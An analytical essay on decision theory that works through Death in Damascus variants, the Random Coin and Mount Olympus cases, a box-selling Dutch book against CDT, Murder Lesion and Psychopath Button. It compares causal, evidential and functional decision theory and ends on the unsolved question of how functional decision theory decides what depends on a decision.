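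An FDT agent thinks that if she had fled to Aleppo, she would have died there and been a dollar poorer. When she imagines fleeing, she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, and so a different entry in Death's book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this matches what she and the CDT agent both believe, that Death will be wherever they go. But the CDT agent sets this belief aside when she compares her options. At the equilibrium, she treats each city as giving her about an even chance of survival, although she is certain that she will die. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls it "cold comfort" to know that she would have lived elsewhere, in the CDT sense of "would".

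*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that anyone who accepts the equilibrium approach has already accepted FDT's point. Suppose that instead of choosing a city, the agent chooses a probability *x* of fleeing, and a random process that Death can also predict then picks the city. Death foresees both *x* and the result, so she is sure to die whatever *x* she chooses. If she takes this into account, each choice is worth −$*x*, the expected cost of fleeing, and the best is *x* = 0, which means staying put. The post says it is arbitrary to let her treat her inclinations as evidence about Death but not her choice of *x*.

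In Joyce's version of CDT, the agent uses everything she knows about her inclinations to form one opinion about where Death is, and then judges every option by that opinion. In the post, she forms a new opinion for each value of *x*. Joyce regards this as the basic mistake in EDT, which assesses each act as if the agent were certain to do it. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the equilibrium and still reject the post's calculation.

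So neither side can show that the other is using the wrong "would have". The CDT agent imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake, while the FDT agent imagines a different entry in a book written before she chose. But the causal decision theorist has fewer arguments here than in Newcomb's problem. Neither city causally dominates the other, so she can't say that fleeing is better wherever Death is. She also can't complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, since Death kills everyone. Her only argument for fleeing is that it might have worked if Death had been in Damascus, and she knows that if she flees, he won't be there. If fleeing is a mistake, it costs her a dollar here, but she can lose much more if she can also buy a truly random coin or climb Mount Olympus.

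## Death in Damascus with more options: a random coin and a mountain

A CDT agent who flees in Death in Damascus wastes a dollar, but in a variant that Arif Ahmed published in 2014 as "Dicing with Death", she gives up an even chance of survival. Death has again chosen a city by predicting where she will be, but she can travel to Aleppo for free. She can also pay a small fee to let a truly random coin choose her city, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Levinstein and Soares retell it as "Random Coin" in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with a $1 fee and a life again worth $1,000.

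### Why FDT buys the coin and CDT doesn't

The FDT agent sets her decision node to each option in turn.

- If she sets it to "Damascus", Death is in Damascus, and she gets $0.
- If she sets it to "Aleppo", Death is in Aleppo, and she gets $0.
- If she sets it to "buy the coin", Death foresees the purchase but not the result. Whichever city he picks, the coin sends her to the other one half the time, so she gets 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

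She buys the coin, and would pay any price below $500 for it. If Death is an imperfect predictor who is right about her city with probability *t*, each city is worth $1,000(1 − *t*), so a $1 coin is still the best option whenever *t* is above 50.1%. An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on each act.

The CDT agent uses the same probability *p* that Death is in Damascus for all three options. Staying is worth $1,000(1 − *p*) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000*p*. These add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth $499 whatever *p* is, so she never buys it, and she would refuse it even if it cost only a cent. Lu (2018) defends CDT against Ahmed in *On Dicing with Death* but accepts this derivation.

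All three agents value the coin at $499, but they disagree about the cities. The CDT agent values each city at $500 when she is at her deliberative equilibrium.

### Which random events Death can predict

Death foresees whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he foresees where she will go. This last assumption is strong for a CDT agent, because her deliberation ends in a tie between the cities. Something other than her reasoning has to break the tie, and Death must be able to predict that too.

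Schwarz's reply to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, works out what happens if Death has different powers. These are the averages with the payoffs used here.

| Can Death predict the coin? | Can Death predict how a tie will break? | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stays undecided, $500 | Buys the coin, $499 |
| Yes | No | Stays undecided, $500 | May pick either city, $0 |
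| No | Yes | Seems to stay undecided, $0 | Buys the coin, $499 |
| Yes | Yes | Seems to stay undecided, $0 | May pick either city, $0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row. Schwarz points out that CDT does better than EDT in the first two rows and equally well in the last, so Ahmed has picked the only combination in which CDT does worse.

But the first two rows count against EDT only if the EDT agent can't choose to leave the decision to her own unpredictable tie-break. If that option were available, both an EDT agent and an FDT agent would value it at $500 and take it. A CDT agent gets the $500 only because her deliberation happens to leave her undecided.

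### Doubts about Death's powers

Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe the story. If the agent can't tell how her own deliberation will end, it is unclear how Death can. He might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has probably never been in a situation like this. If she had met Death several times and survived, she would have good reason to think him a poor predictor. He might instead simulate her reasoning from her beliefs and desires, but then his simulation would stop at the same tie she reaches.

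This argument isn't convincing, because a tie-break can seem random to the agent and still have physical causes that Death could copy. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, consider an agent that is a deterministic computer program. Anyone with its source code can predict what it will do, however it decides. If a CDT agent had to be unpredictable, no such program could follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory.

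Lu also asks why the agent should pay to randomise when she could do it for free. The philosopher William Harper thought that an undecided CDT agent turns herself into a chance device. If Death can't predict that device, she gets an even chance of survival without paying. She could also toss the coin she was going to pay with. Lu objects that Ahmed lets the agent buy a random act but implicitly forbids her to perform one herself.

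That would be a good reason not to buy the coin in ordinary life, where coins are easy to come by. But it moves the agent to the first row of the table, so it doesn't settle what she should do if the coin for sale is the only thing Death can't predict.

### Whether the coin improves her chances

Lu thinks the agent should refuse the coin even if Death has all the powers Ahmed gives him. Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. In both, the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar on her hand.

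In one version, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's muscles and face as she runs up. The kicker should use the gadget, and a CDT agent would, because it stops him from predicting well. In the other version, he decides which way to dive as soon as she walks onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then leave her with a scar and no benefit. On this view, people want to buy the coin because they confuse Death, who has already made his prediction, with a goalkeeper who is still watching.

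The second kick is a good test of what one thinks about the coin, but it doesn't independently support refusing the gadget. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties with his eyes closed, a kicker who picks a side herself scores 1% of the time, and one who uses the gadget scores half the time. An FDT agent who thinks his guess depends on her decision procedure will use the gadget, and anyone who doesn't already accept CDT may well agree with her.

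Levinstein and Soares, on the other side, face a similar difficulty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they doubt that even staunch defenders of CDT would turn down the coin. They say the coin raises the agent's chance of survival from zero to a half, but a CDT agent would deny this, because she thinks she already has about an even chance in either city. Lu says outright that taking the coin isn't rational.

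Schwarz tests the intuition in favour of the coin by supposing that the agent would lose her arms if she used it. If she is fairly sure that she will use it, she thinks Death is about equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo then seems to offer the same chance of survival, and she would keep her arms. He suspects that people favour the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be rational. An FDT agent would reply that if her procedure had output "Aleppo", Death would have been there.

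Lu's last reply, familiar from Newcomb's problem, is that CDT makes the best of bad options. The reply is less persuasive here because people who buy the coin don't start with better options, whereas Spencer and Wells could say that one-boxers end up richer because they choose in better rooms. Everyone who meets Death has one safe city and one deadly one, and can buy the same coin at the same price. Half of those who buy it live, while those who choose for themselves all die. Death also isn't punishing anyone for how they deliberate, since he kills whoever turns up in his city.

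### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

An agent who refuses the coin misses a good offer, but nobody profits from her refusal. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a problem in which a seller profits from the buyer's choice. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

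The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, so buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. Declining is worth $0, so EDT and FDT agents decline.

A CDT agent reasons from what is already in the boxes. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3. The probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. She expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

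The online entry *Death in Damascus* describes a similar trick. While choosing her city, a CDT agent can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. At least one city always seems to offer her an even chance of survival or better, so the ticket seems worth at least $5.50 if she goes there. Once she has chosen, she expects Death to be in that city, so she will sell the ticket back for a cent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn their problem into a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee it a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers.

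Defenders of CDT can point out that CDT agents also change their minds over time in Newcomb's problem, as EDT agents do when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an event explains the change in each of those cases. The CDT agent loses her influence over the box, and the EDT agent sees what is in it. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes.

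These schemes also need much less predictive power than Death has. A seller who is right 55% of the time can profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still thinks one box is worth at least $1.05, but the one she buys pays out only $0.945 on average. People are often predictable to this degree even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players.

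A free, unpredictable coin would protect a buyer who used it, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers to use it. The seller can also discourage randomising by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin then causes a loss even by CDT's standards, so the CDT agent will choose a box without the coin, as before.

### Versions of CDT that buy the coin

The Random Coin argument is against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges in a note that another version might recommend buying the coin, and there are at least two candidates.

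Schwarz derives one from Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent compares each option with the value of her present state of indecision. Normally that value is a weighted average of the options she is wavering between. But if Death can foresee how the tie will break, an undecided agent is certain to meet him, so her indecision is worth $0. Both cities and the coin look better to her than that, so she can't rationally remain undecided. She can't settle on buying the coin either, because going straight to a city would then look a dollar better.

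Schwarz concludes that CDT may have no stable recommendation here, which he admits is "a little awkward". He suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation in such cases, or might need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. An agent who picks the state that is worth most while she is in it will decide to buy the coin.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a pessimistic version of CDT, in which the agent considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. In their problem, she declines to buy either box because each might be the empty one. If she judges the cities and the coin this way, each city is worth $0 at worst and the coin is worth $499, so she buys the coin. But she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every set of probabilities.

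Oesterheld and Conitzer find other repairs less successful. One requires that an agent still favour an act after deciding on it. None of the three options in the box problem passes this test, because an agent who expects to buy one box prefers the other, and an agent who expects to buy neither thinks both are full and so wants to buy one. Another repair, following whatever plan a CDT agent would have committed to on Monday, avoids paying the $0.20 but doesn't help when the only decision is whether to buy a box. They call their problem "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but accept that a substantially modified version of CDT could survive it.

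### Climbing Mount Olympus

Levinstein and Soares want a case that no such modification can handle, so they remove the coin and add a mountain. In "Death on Olympus", the agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. As before, Death has predicted where she will go, and she lives if he is somewhere else. Here survival means living forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

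Surviving on the mountain is therefore worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1, and dying there is worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, climbing pays less than either going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus, so both cities causally dominate it. A CDT agent therefore rules out the mountain and chooses one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and she gets $0. An FDT agent values "Aleppo" and "Damascus" at $0 each and "Olympus" at $500, so she climbs.

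Climbing looks worse to the CDT agent than either city whatever she believes about Death, so she would reject it whether or not her deliberation has reached an equilibrium. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* argues that unstable decisions are fascinating but cause no difficulty for CDT. Someone could accept that and still think CDT is wrong to reject climbing.

The coin is different because neither city dominates it. If Death is in Damascus and the coin sends the agent to Aleppo, she ends up $999 better off than if she had stayed. A version of CDT can therefore recommend the coin without giving up causal dominance. The pessimistic version does this, but it still does not recommend climbing Olympus, because climbing is worth −$1 at worst and each city is worth $0 at worst.

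Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that every standard version of CDT forbids climbing. The one possible exception they know of is an unusual version by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz's suggested rule could be another. No option in Olympus is stable, and an agent who has decided to climb values her state at $500, more than she would after deciding on any other option. Under the rule, she should therefore climb unless she had already excluded dominated acts.

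A two-boxer can also give up causal dominance, as Spencer and Wells do. Their own argument for two-boxing applies only if the agent can settle on the act with the best outcome and still know that it is best. In Olympus she can't, because whichever place she settles on, another would have been better. Their argument therefore gives her no reason to avoid the mountain.

Causal decision theorists who do rely on dominance may say that the case begs the question. They already choose the dominant act in Newcomb's problem, knowing that it will leave them poorer, and could do the same here. But a CDT agent who finds the opaque box empty in Newcomb's problem can at least say that she got as much as she could have. In Olympus, by CDT's own account of what would have happened otherwise, she misses out on $1,000, because she gets nothing and could have had $1,000 in the other city. The climber misses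 out on only $500, because he gets $500 and could have had $1,000 in either city.

Lu's doubts about Death still apply, because a CDT agent remains undecided between the two cities. If Death couldn't predict how she would break the tie, she would survive half the time and average $500, the same as an agent who climbs. Making the talk with the gods worth $1,901 avoids this problem, because dying on Olympus would then be worth $900. Both cities would still dominate climbing, but climbing would beat even a free and unpredictable coin.

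### Where EDT and FDT part

An EDT agent also buys the coin and climbs the mountain. Buying the coin is good evidence that she will survive, and climbing is good evidence that Death is on Olympus. The FDT agent gets the same figures because she thinks Death's location depends on the output of her decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* claims that only FDT is right for the right reasons, but neither case shows this. Levinstein and Soares rely on XOR blackmail to show that evidence of a good outcome isn't always a reason to act.

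The two theories can disagree in Random Coin if the correlation has a different source. Suppose Death makes no forecast and waits in the city where the agent was born. The agent doesn't know which city that was, but 99% of people end up in their native city. An EDT agent who applies this statistic to herself thinks she has a 1% chance of surviving in either city, so each city is worth $10 to her, and she would pay up to $490 for the coin.

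An FDT agent has no reason to draw an arrow from her decision node to her birthplace, so she reasons as a CDT agent would. One of the cities is at least 50% likely to be safe, so going there is worth at least $500 to her, and she doesn't buy the coin.

The EDT agent could object that people who buy the coin still survive far more often than those who don't, which is the kind of evidence FDT's supporters used against CDT. The FDT agent would answer that the statistic can't apply to people who decide the way she does. If they all have the same information, they all go to the same city, wherever they were born. If half of them were born in each city, half survive without paying for a coin.

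In Ahmed's original case, where Death does make a forecast, the FDT agent doesn't need to be sure that the forecast depends on her decision procedure. Suppose she gives probability *r* to the graph in which it does, and the rest to one in which Death's location merely correlates with her choice. The coin is her best option, whatever she expects to do, as long as *r* is above 50.1%. Climbing Olympus requires *r* to be above about two-thirds. Both figures are far below the 99.9% she needed in the plain version of Death in Damascus, where being right saved her only a dollar.

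## Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button: cases with more than one model

In the Death problems, Death has forecast the agent's choice, so it is clear where FDT's extra arrow belongs. It is much less clear in Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button, which Levinstein and Soares discuss in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Each description fits several graphs, and FDT's advice depends on the graph. Andy Egan published both problems in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT.

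### Psychopath Button

An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would much prefer a world without them, but she would far rather live among them than die, and she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares give no figures, so suppose that she values a world without psychopaths at 10, dying at −1,000 and leaving things as they are at 0, and that one person in 200 is a psychopath.

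A CDT agent can't change whether she is a psychopath. If she thinks she is one with probability *q*, pressing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, which is positive when *q* is below about 0.99%. She starts at 0.5%, so pressing looks better. But the more she leans towards pressing, the more confident she should be that she is a psychopath. As Schwarz points out, whichever option she leans towards, the other then looks better, as in Death in Damascus. If all psychopaths press and nobody else does, she reaches deliberative equilibrium when she is about 1% likely to press. Levinstein and Soares think this is close to the right answer, though it still allows her to press occasionally.

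They think the most natural graph for an FDT agent has two arrows out of the decision node, one to her act and one to whether she is a psychopath. On their account, psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and how she would act depends on her decision function. If she sets the node to "press", she is a psychopath and dies, whereas "refrain" gets her 0, so she refrains. They grant that she was born either a psychopath or not, and that pressing can't cause her to become one. But they think whether she is one still depends on her function's output, as the entry in Death's book does.

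In this graph, a single output determines whether she is a psychopath. The node covers only what she does in front of this button, but being a psychopath presumably involves how she would treat people in many other situations. For the graph to be right, either pressing such a button must be enough to make someone a psychopath, or a function that outputs "press" here must also give callous outputs elsewhere. The first is plausible for a button that kills so many people, but it isn't stated in the story.

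In a note, Levinstein and Soares mention another possible model, in which psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her actions. An arrow then runs from psychopathy to her act, but none from her decision node to psychopathy. They don't work out FDT's advice for this version, but the calculation is short.

Suppose a psychopath's hand presses the button half the time regardless of her decision, and otherwise follows her decision function. Setting the node to "press" gains the agent 10 if she isn't a psychopath (probability 0.995) and loses her 1,000 if she is one and her hand hasn't acted by itself (probability 0.0025). In the remaining cases she dies either way. Pressing is better by 9.95 − 2.5 = 7.45, so she presses.

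Her answer now depends on how common psychopaths are in the population rather than among people who press. If 2% of people were psychopaths, her expected gain from pressing would be 9.8 and her expected loss would be 10, so she would not press.

The verdict that she should press also conflicts with the story. If FDT agents who aren't psychopaths press the button, it is false that only a psychopath would press it. The agent could believe that claim only about other people, but then it would not be evidence about whether she is a psychopath. If the claim also covers people who decide as she does, the second model contradicts it with the original figures, so we need a different model.

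### Murder Lesion

Joyce discusses a version of Egan's other problem that has exact figures. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot, and she cares only about whether shooting him would leave her fellow citizens better off. Life in the country will improve if she hits him, but he will make it much worse if she misses. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and all of them hit.

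| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shoots | −30 | 10 |
| Agent refrains | 0 | 0 |

16% of people shoot and miss, 8% shoot and hit, and 76% refrain. Two-thirds of shooters have the lesion, and the average payoff for shooters is about −16.7, so an EDT agent refrains.

A CDT agent who thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so at first she favours it. Egan concluded that CDT recommends shooting. He considered this plainly irrational, because someone who chooses to shoot can confidently expect to miss.

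*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* replies that Egan holds CDT to its earlier recommendation after the agent's beliefs have changed. CDT favours shooting while she thinks she probably lacks the lesion. Once she notices her inclination to shoot and takes it as a sign of the lesion, CDT favours refraining. Each recommendation is right for her beliefs at the time, and Egan's intuition matches the second.

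Joyce requires her to keep deliberating until she reaches equilibrium. This happens when she is 25% confident that she has the lesion, because shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as refraining. She may then either shoot or refrain.

Joyce also distrusts the intuition against shooting, because it weakens when the story changes. Suppose the despot is on his way to murder ten people. If the agent doesn't shoot, they die (−10). If she shoots and hits him, they live (0). If she misses, he kills them and makes life terrible for everyone else (−40). Every payoff is 10 lower than before, so she faces the same choice, but Joyce thinks some people will be less comfortable with refraining when it means letting the ten die.

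### How often a CDT agent shoots

Levinstein and Soares claim that CDT agents will shoot with 25% probability "no matter how strong the correlation between shooting and shaky hands." But 25% is the agent's equilibrium probability of having the lesion, not her probability of shooting. Let *s* be the probability that she shoots. In the population, two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, as does one in 19 of those who refrain. If she applies these proportions to herself, then

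*s* × 2/3 + (1 − *s*) × 1/19 = 0.25,

which makes *s* about 32%.

This assumes that deliberating changes how likely she thinks she is to shoot, but not how strongly shooting would indicate that she has the lesion. Joyce leaves that open. He lists several ways the lesion could influence her, one of which is by directly causing her act. In that case the 80% and 10% shooting rates stay fixed, and her probability of shooting is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%.

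When the correlation is perfect, shooting and having the lesion always go together, so both have a probability of 25%. Levinstein and Soares's average payoff of −7.5 for CDT agents is about right for the nearly perfect correlation they later discuss. With the stated frequencies and a 32% chance of shooting, the average is about −5.4. That is still worse than the 0 a CDT agent would get by always refraining, so the mistake doesn't remove their objection to CDT.

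The objection also assumes that CDT agents shoot as often as they expect to, whereas Joyce's version of CDT allows an agent to refrain every time. The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends this assumption by arguing that a rational agent's beliefs should match the frequencies. If she often faced such choices and predictably acted differently from how she expected to, she would be ignoring evidence about herself. But this standard also counts against the equilibrium. If everyone in the population deliberated this way, they would all be 25% sure of having a lesion that only 20% of them have.

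### Where the lesion goes in FDT's graph

An FDT agent could seemingly use the CDT agent's graph and replace the node for her act with her decision node, so that an arrow runs from the lesion to her decision. Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT would then reach the same answer as CDT, which would cast doubt on their view that CDT goes wrong by ignoring subjunctive dependence.

In Murder Lesion, FDT rules out a graph with an arrow from the lesion to the decision node, because it allows no arrows into that node. A lesion can't change what a fixed function outputs.

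If everyone ran the same function on the same inputs, and that function fully determined their acts, people with and without the lesion would shoot equally often. They don't, so something else must influence some of their acts. In the original smoking lesion problem, the lesion changed what people wanted, and so which function they ran. Here the lesion gives people nerve, but the agent cares only about her fellow citizens whether or not she has it. A model of the problem has to specify how the lesion and the function jointly produce the act.

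In one version, from Levinstein and Soares, everyone is born with one of two programs. The first shoots automatically with probability *y*, and the second refrains automatically with probability *y*. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT outputs. People with the lesion have the shooting program with probability *x*, and people without it have the refraining program with probability *x*.

Whichever program the agent has, FDT's output makes a difference only with probability 1 − *y*. In those cases she has the usual 20% chance of having the lesion. The output "refrain" adds nothing to her expected utility, while "shoot" adds

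(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*.

An FDT agent therefore shoots, unless *y* is 1 and her decision never matters.

People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who refrain. If *x* and *y* are both 0.9, about 54% of shooters have the lesion, and the average payoff for all shooters is about −11.8. But most of the shooters who miss fire automatically, so they would have shot whatever FDT had output. Outputting "refrain" would have prevented only the shots FDT controls, four-fifths of which hit the despot, so it would have made the population worse off by 0.2 per person.

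Joyce would probably object to the automatic acts. He says an agent can't really see herself as free if a lesion directly causes her acts, because she could know that shooting was best and still doubt that she would do it. Levinstein and Soares accept this loss of control, which *y* measures.

### Two models with the same frequencies

This version also can't produce the frequencies in the problem. If FDT outputs "shoot", people refrain only when they do so automatically. For 20% of people with the lesion to refrain, (1 − *x*)*y* must be 0.2, and for 90% of people without it to refrain, *xy* must be 0.9. Adding the two equations gives *y* = 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. The frequencies would fit if FDT output "refrain", with *y* at 0.9 and *x* at 8/9, but FDT outputs "shoot" in this model.

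The difficulty arises from the assumption that automatic acts are equally common among people with and without the lesion. Without it, at least two models reproduce the stated frequencies exactly, even if everyone follows FDT.

| | Model A, lesion | Model A, no lesion | Model B, lesion | Model B, no lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots automatically | 70% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Refrains automatically | 20% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
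| Follows the decision function | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

In model A, the output "shoot" adds 0.2 × 0.1 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 to expected utility, so FDT agents shoot. In model B, it adds 0.2 × 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.4, so they refrain. In both models, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of everyone else shoot.

The verdicts differ because the models differ in who controls their own actions. People with the lesion make up a fifth of those whose decision matters in model A, and a third in model B. An FDT agent should shoot only if this share is below 25%. Levinstein and Soares say that, where FDT is in control, it should consider only the initial probability of having the lesion, the graph and the payoffs. That works in their version because people with and without the lesion are equally likely to be in control. In model B, the fact that an agent's decision matters is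 evidence that she has the lesion.

### Can the modeller choose the verdict?

A critic could object that an advocate of FDT can pick a verdict first and then draw a graph that produces it. Levinstein and Soares answer in advance that different details can create different problems with different correct solutions.

This is a good answer for models A and B. They differ in how often people with the lesion act on their decisions, which a neurologist could in principle find out. An agent who didn't know could weight the two models by her confidence in each, and she should shoot only if she thinks A is more than twice as likely as B.

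CDT's advice also depends on details that the story leaves out. Joyce imagines a device in the agent's brain that has a 20% chance of switching her into the lesioned state at the moment she chooses. She then learns nothing about the lesion by deliberating, and is in the same position as someone whose gun misfires 20% of the time. Joyce says that the agent should shoot, and that CDT recommends it.

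Levinstein and Soares didn't choose their version of Murder Lesion to suit people's intuitions, since FDT recommends shooting in it and Egan thinks shooting is irrational. They do acknowledge that the problem is underspecified for a functional decision theorist, but not for a causal decision theorist who thinks she can intervene directly on her acts.

Their answer works less well for Psychopath Button. Scientists could investigate whether psychopathy affects people's choices without going through their reasoning. But if it works through their reasoning, the modeller still has to decide whether the arrow runs from psychopathy to the function's output or from the output to psychopathy. Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow from the output to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, whereas Levinstein and Soares make psychopathy depend on the output in Psychopath Button.

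Treating Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button differently is defensible. A surgeon could find a lesion without knowing how the patient makes decisions, whereas on Levinstein and Soares's account someone is a psychopath only because of what she would decide. But suppose all psychopaths were born with a distinctive brain structure that shaped how they reasoned. Two people could then agree about everyone's brain and behaviour, yet disagree about whether psychopathy is the structure or the pattern of decisions it produces. FDT's advice could depend on the answer, which no experiment would settle.

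With the figures used above, though, an agent unsure which of the two models of Psychopath Button is right doesn't need to settle the question. Pressing gains her at most 9.95 if the condition bypasses her reasoning, and loses her 1,000 if it consists in how she would decide. She should therefore refrain if she gives the second model even a 1% chance.

Levinstein and Soares are inconsistent about how much freedom the modeller has. They say it is clear in every problem they consider what depends on the agent's decision, and they add in a note that their cases always determine a unique graph. Yet they describe "a variety of options" for modelling Psychopath Button and call their version of Murder Lesion one of many.

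They also say that, as far as they can tell, no other reading of Murder Lesion creates a problem for FDT. This isn't strong evidence for the theory. If its advocates can respond to any unwelcome verdict by saying that the graph described a different problem, no verdict could count against it. A fair test of FDT would require drawing the graph from the description before doing the arithmetic. FDT's rule about the decision node excludes one graph of Murder Lesion in advance, but it allows both model A and model B.

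## Deciding what depends on the decision

Murder Lesion fits more than one graph because its description leaves out how the lesion works. Even with a complete description, an FDT agent would need a rule to draw the graph, one for deciding which parts of the world depend on the output of her decision function. The theory doesn't yet have such a rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the dependence graph as an input and call the task of working it out from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They aren't sure that Pearl's framework, from which they take the idea of an intervention, can solve it. Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that there is "no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". Counterlogicals are conditionals whose "if" clause is logically impossible, such as one supposing that a fixed function gives a different answer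 than it does. A theory of functional similarity would specify how alike two procedures must be for a change in one's output to imply a change in the other's.

A CDT agent needs a graph too, but researchers know how to look for causes. They can test a drug by giving it to people chosen at random and comparing them with everyone else. They could also test a predictor on agents who follow different procedures, and check whether the forecasts match the choices. But they can't make one procedure give two different outputs for the same input, because a procedure rewritten to give the other output computes a different function. So they can't observe what the predictor would have forecast in each case.

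Levinstein and Soares think they can manage without a general theory for now, because in all the problems they discuss "it's clear what the dependency hypotheses should be". Dependency hypotheses are claims about what would be true under each possible output of the agent's algorithm.

### The judgement behind each verdict

Their claim covers only the problems in the paper, which include three of the five standard cases, but the same question arises for all five.

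| Problem | What the agent must judge | Support for the judgement | Verdict if she judges the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The prediction depends on her decision function | The predictor has an accurate model of how she decides | Take both boxes |
| Smoking lesion | The lesion and the cancer don't depend on it | A lesion contains no model of how she decides | Refrain |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The driver's judgement depends on what it outputs in town | The driver detects lies, and she knows what she would do | Refuse to pay |
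| XOR blackmail | The termites don't depend on it, though the letter does | Payers and refusers have termites equally often | Pay |
| Death in Damascus | Death's location depends on it | Death is a perfect predictor | No stable answer |

The claim that the dependencies are clear is most convincing for the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail. In both, the agent has to judge that something does *not* depend on her decision function, and what she knows about lesions and termites supports this. A CDT agent makes the same judgement.

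In the other three problems, she needs an arrow that a CDT agent wouldn't draw. In the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, we are told only that the predictor has been right in 99% of similar cases. Yudkowsky and Soares add the assumption that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, which might be a mental model, some notes or a computer simulation. Levinstein and Soares assume only that the prediction depends in some way on her algorithm. Anyone who writes a thought experiment may stipulate how the predictor works, which makes the arrow fairly clear, but the verdict then depends on that stipulation because the predictor's track record alone doesn't support it.

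The driver only detects lies, so his judgement depends on the hitchhiker's own forecast of what she will do in town. Suppose this forecast is right with probability *c*, whether or not she would pay. The driver's judgement then matches what she does with probability 0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*), and an FDT agent pays if this is above about 50.03%. She would therefore pay even if her forecast were right only 51% of the time, provided that it depends on what her decision function outputs in town.

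### How alike two procedures must be

Exact copies of the agent, such as the perfect twin, are the easy case. Levinstein and Soares also want FDT to cover a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, but they say only that the approximation's output should still vary with the agent's.

Besides deciding whether to draw an arrow from the function's output to the prediction, the agent has to judge how much the prediction would vary with that output. In the calculations for Newcomb's problem, the agent bases this judgement on the predictor's 99% record. That record shows how often forecasts have matched choices, which isn't the same as how often a forecast would have changed if the function's output had been different.

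D, a reader of Schwarz's post, described a machine for which the question has practical consequences. An aircraft has three identical autopilots and a circuit that carries out any command that at least two of them give. While the other two are working, no single autopilot can affect the flight, so one that follows CDT has no reason to prefer a good command to a bad one. Its command matters only if another autopilot has failed, in which case the safest course is to divert to the nearest airport. D concluded that CDT autopilots would divert every flight. Schwarz objected to details of the design but agreed that CDT seems to give this advice in a version with three human pilots. He found the result perplexing because such a problem would be relatively easy to set up.

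An FDT autopilot would suppose that the other two give the same command as it does, because they run the same program. But if each autopilot has its own sensors, their readings might differ in the last decimal place. By the strictest standard of similarity, the three programs would then have different inputs, so their outputs would be independent and FDT would give the same answer as CDT. A looser standard that ignores tiny differences would restore the connection, but it might also connect each command with the one given a moment earlier, when the readings were almost the same.

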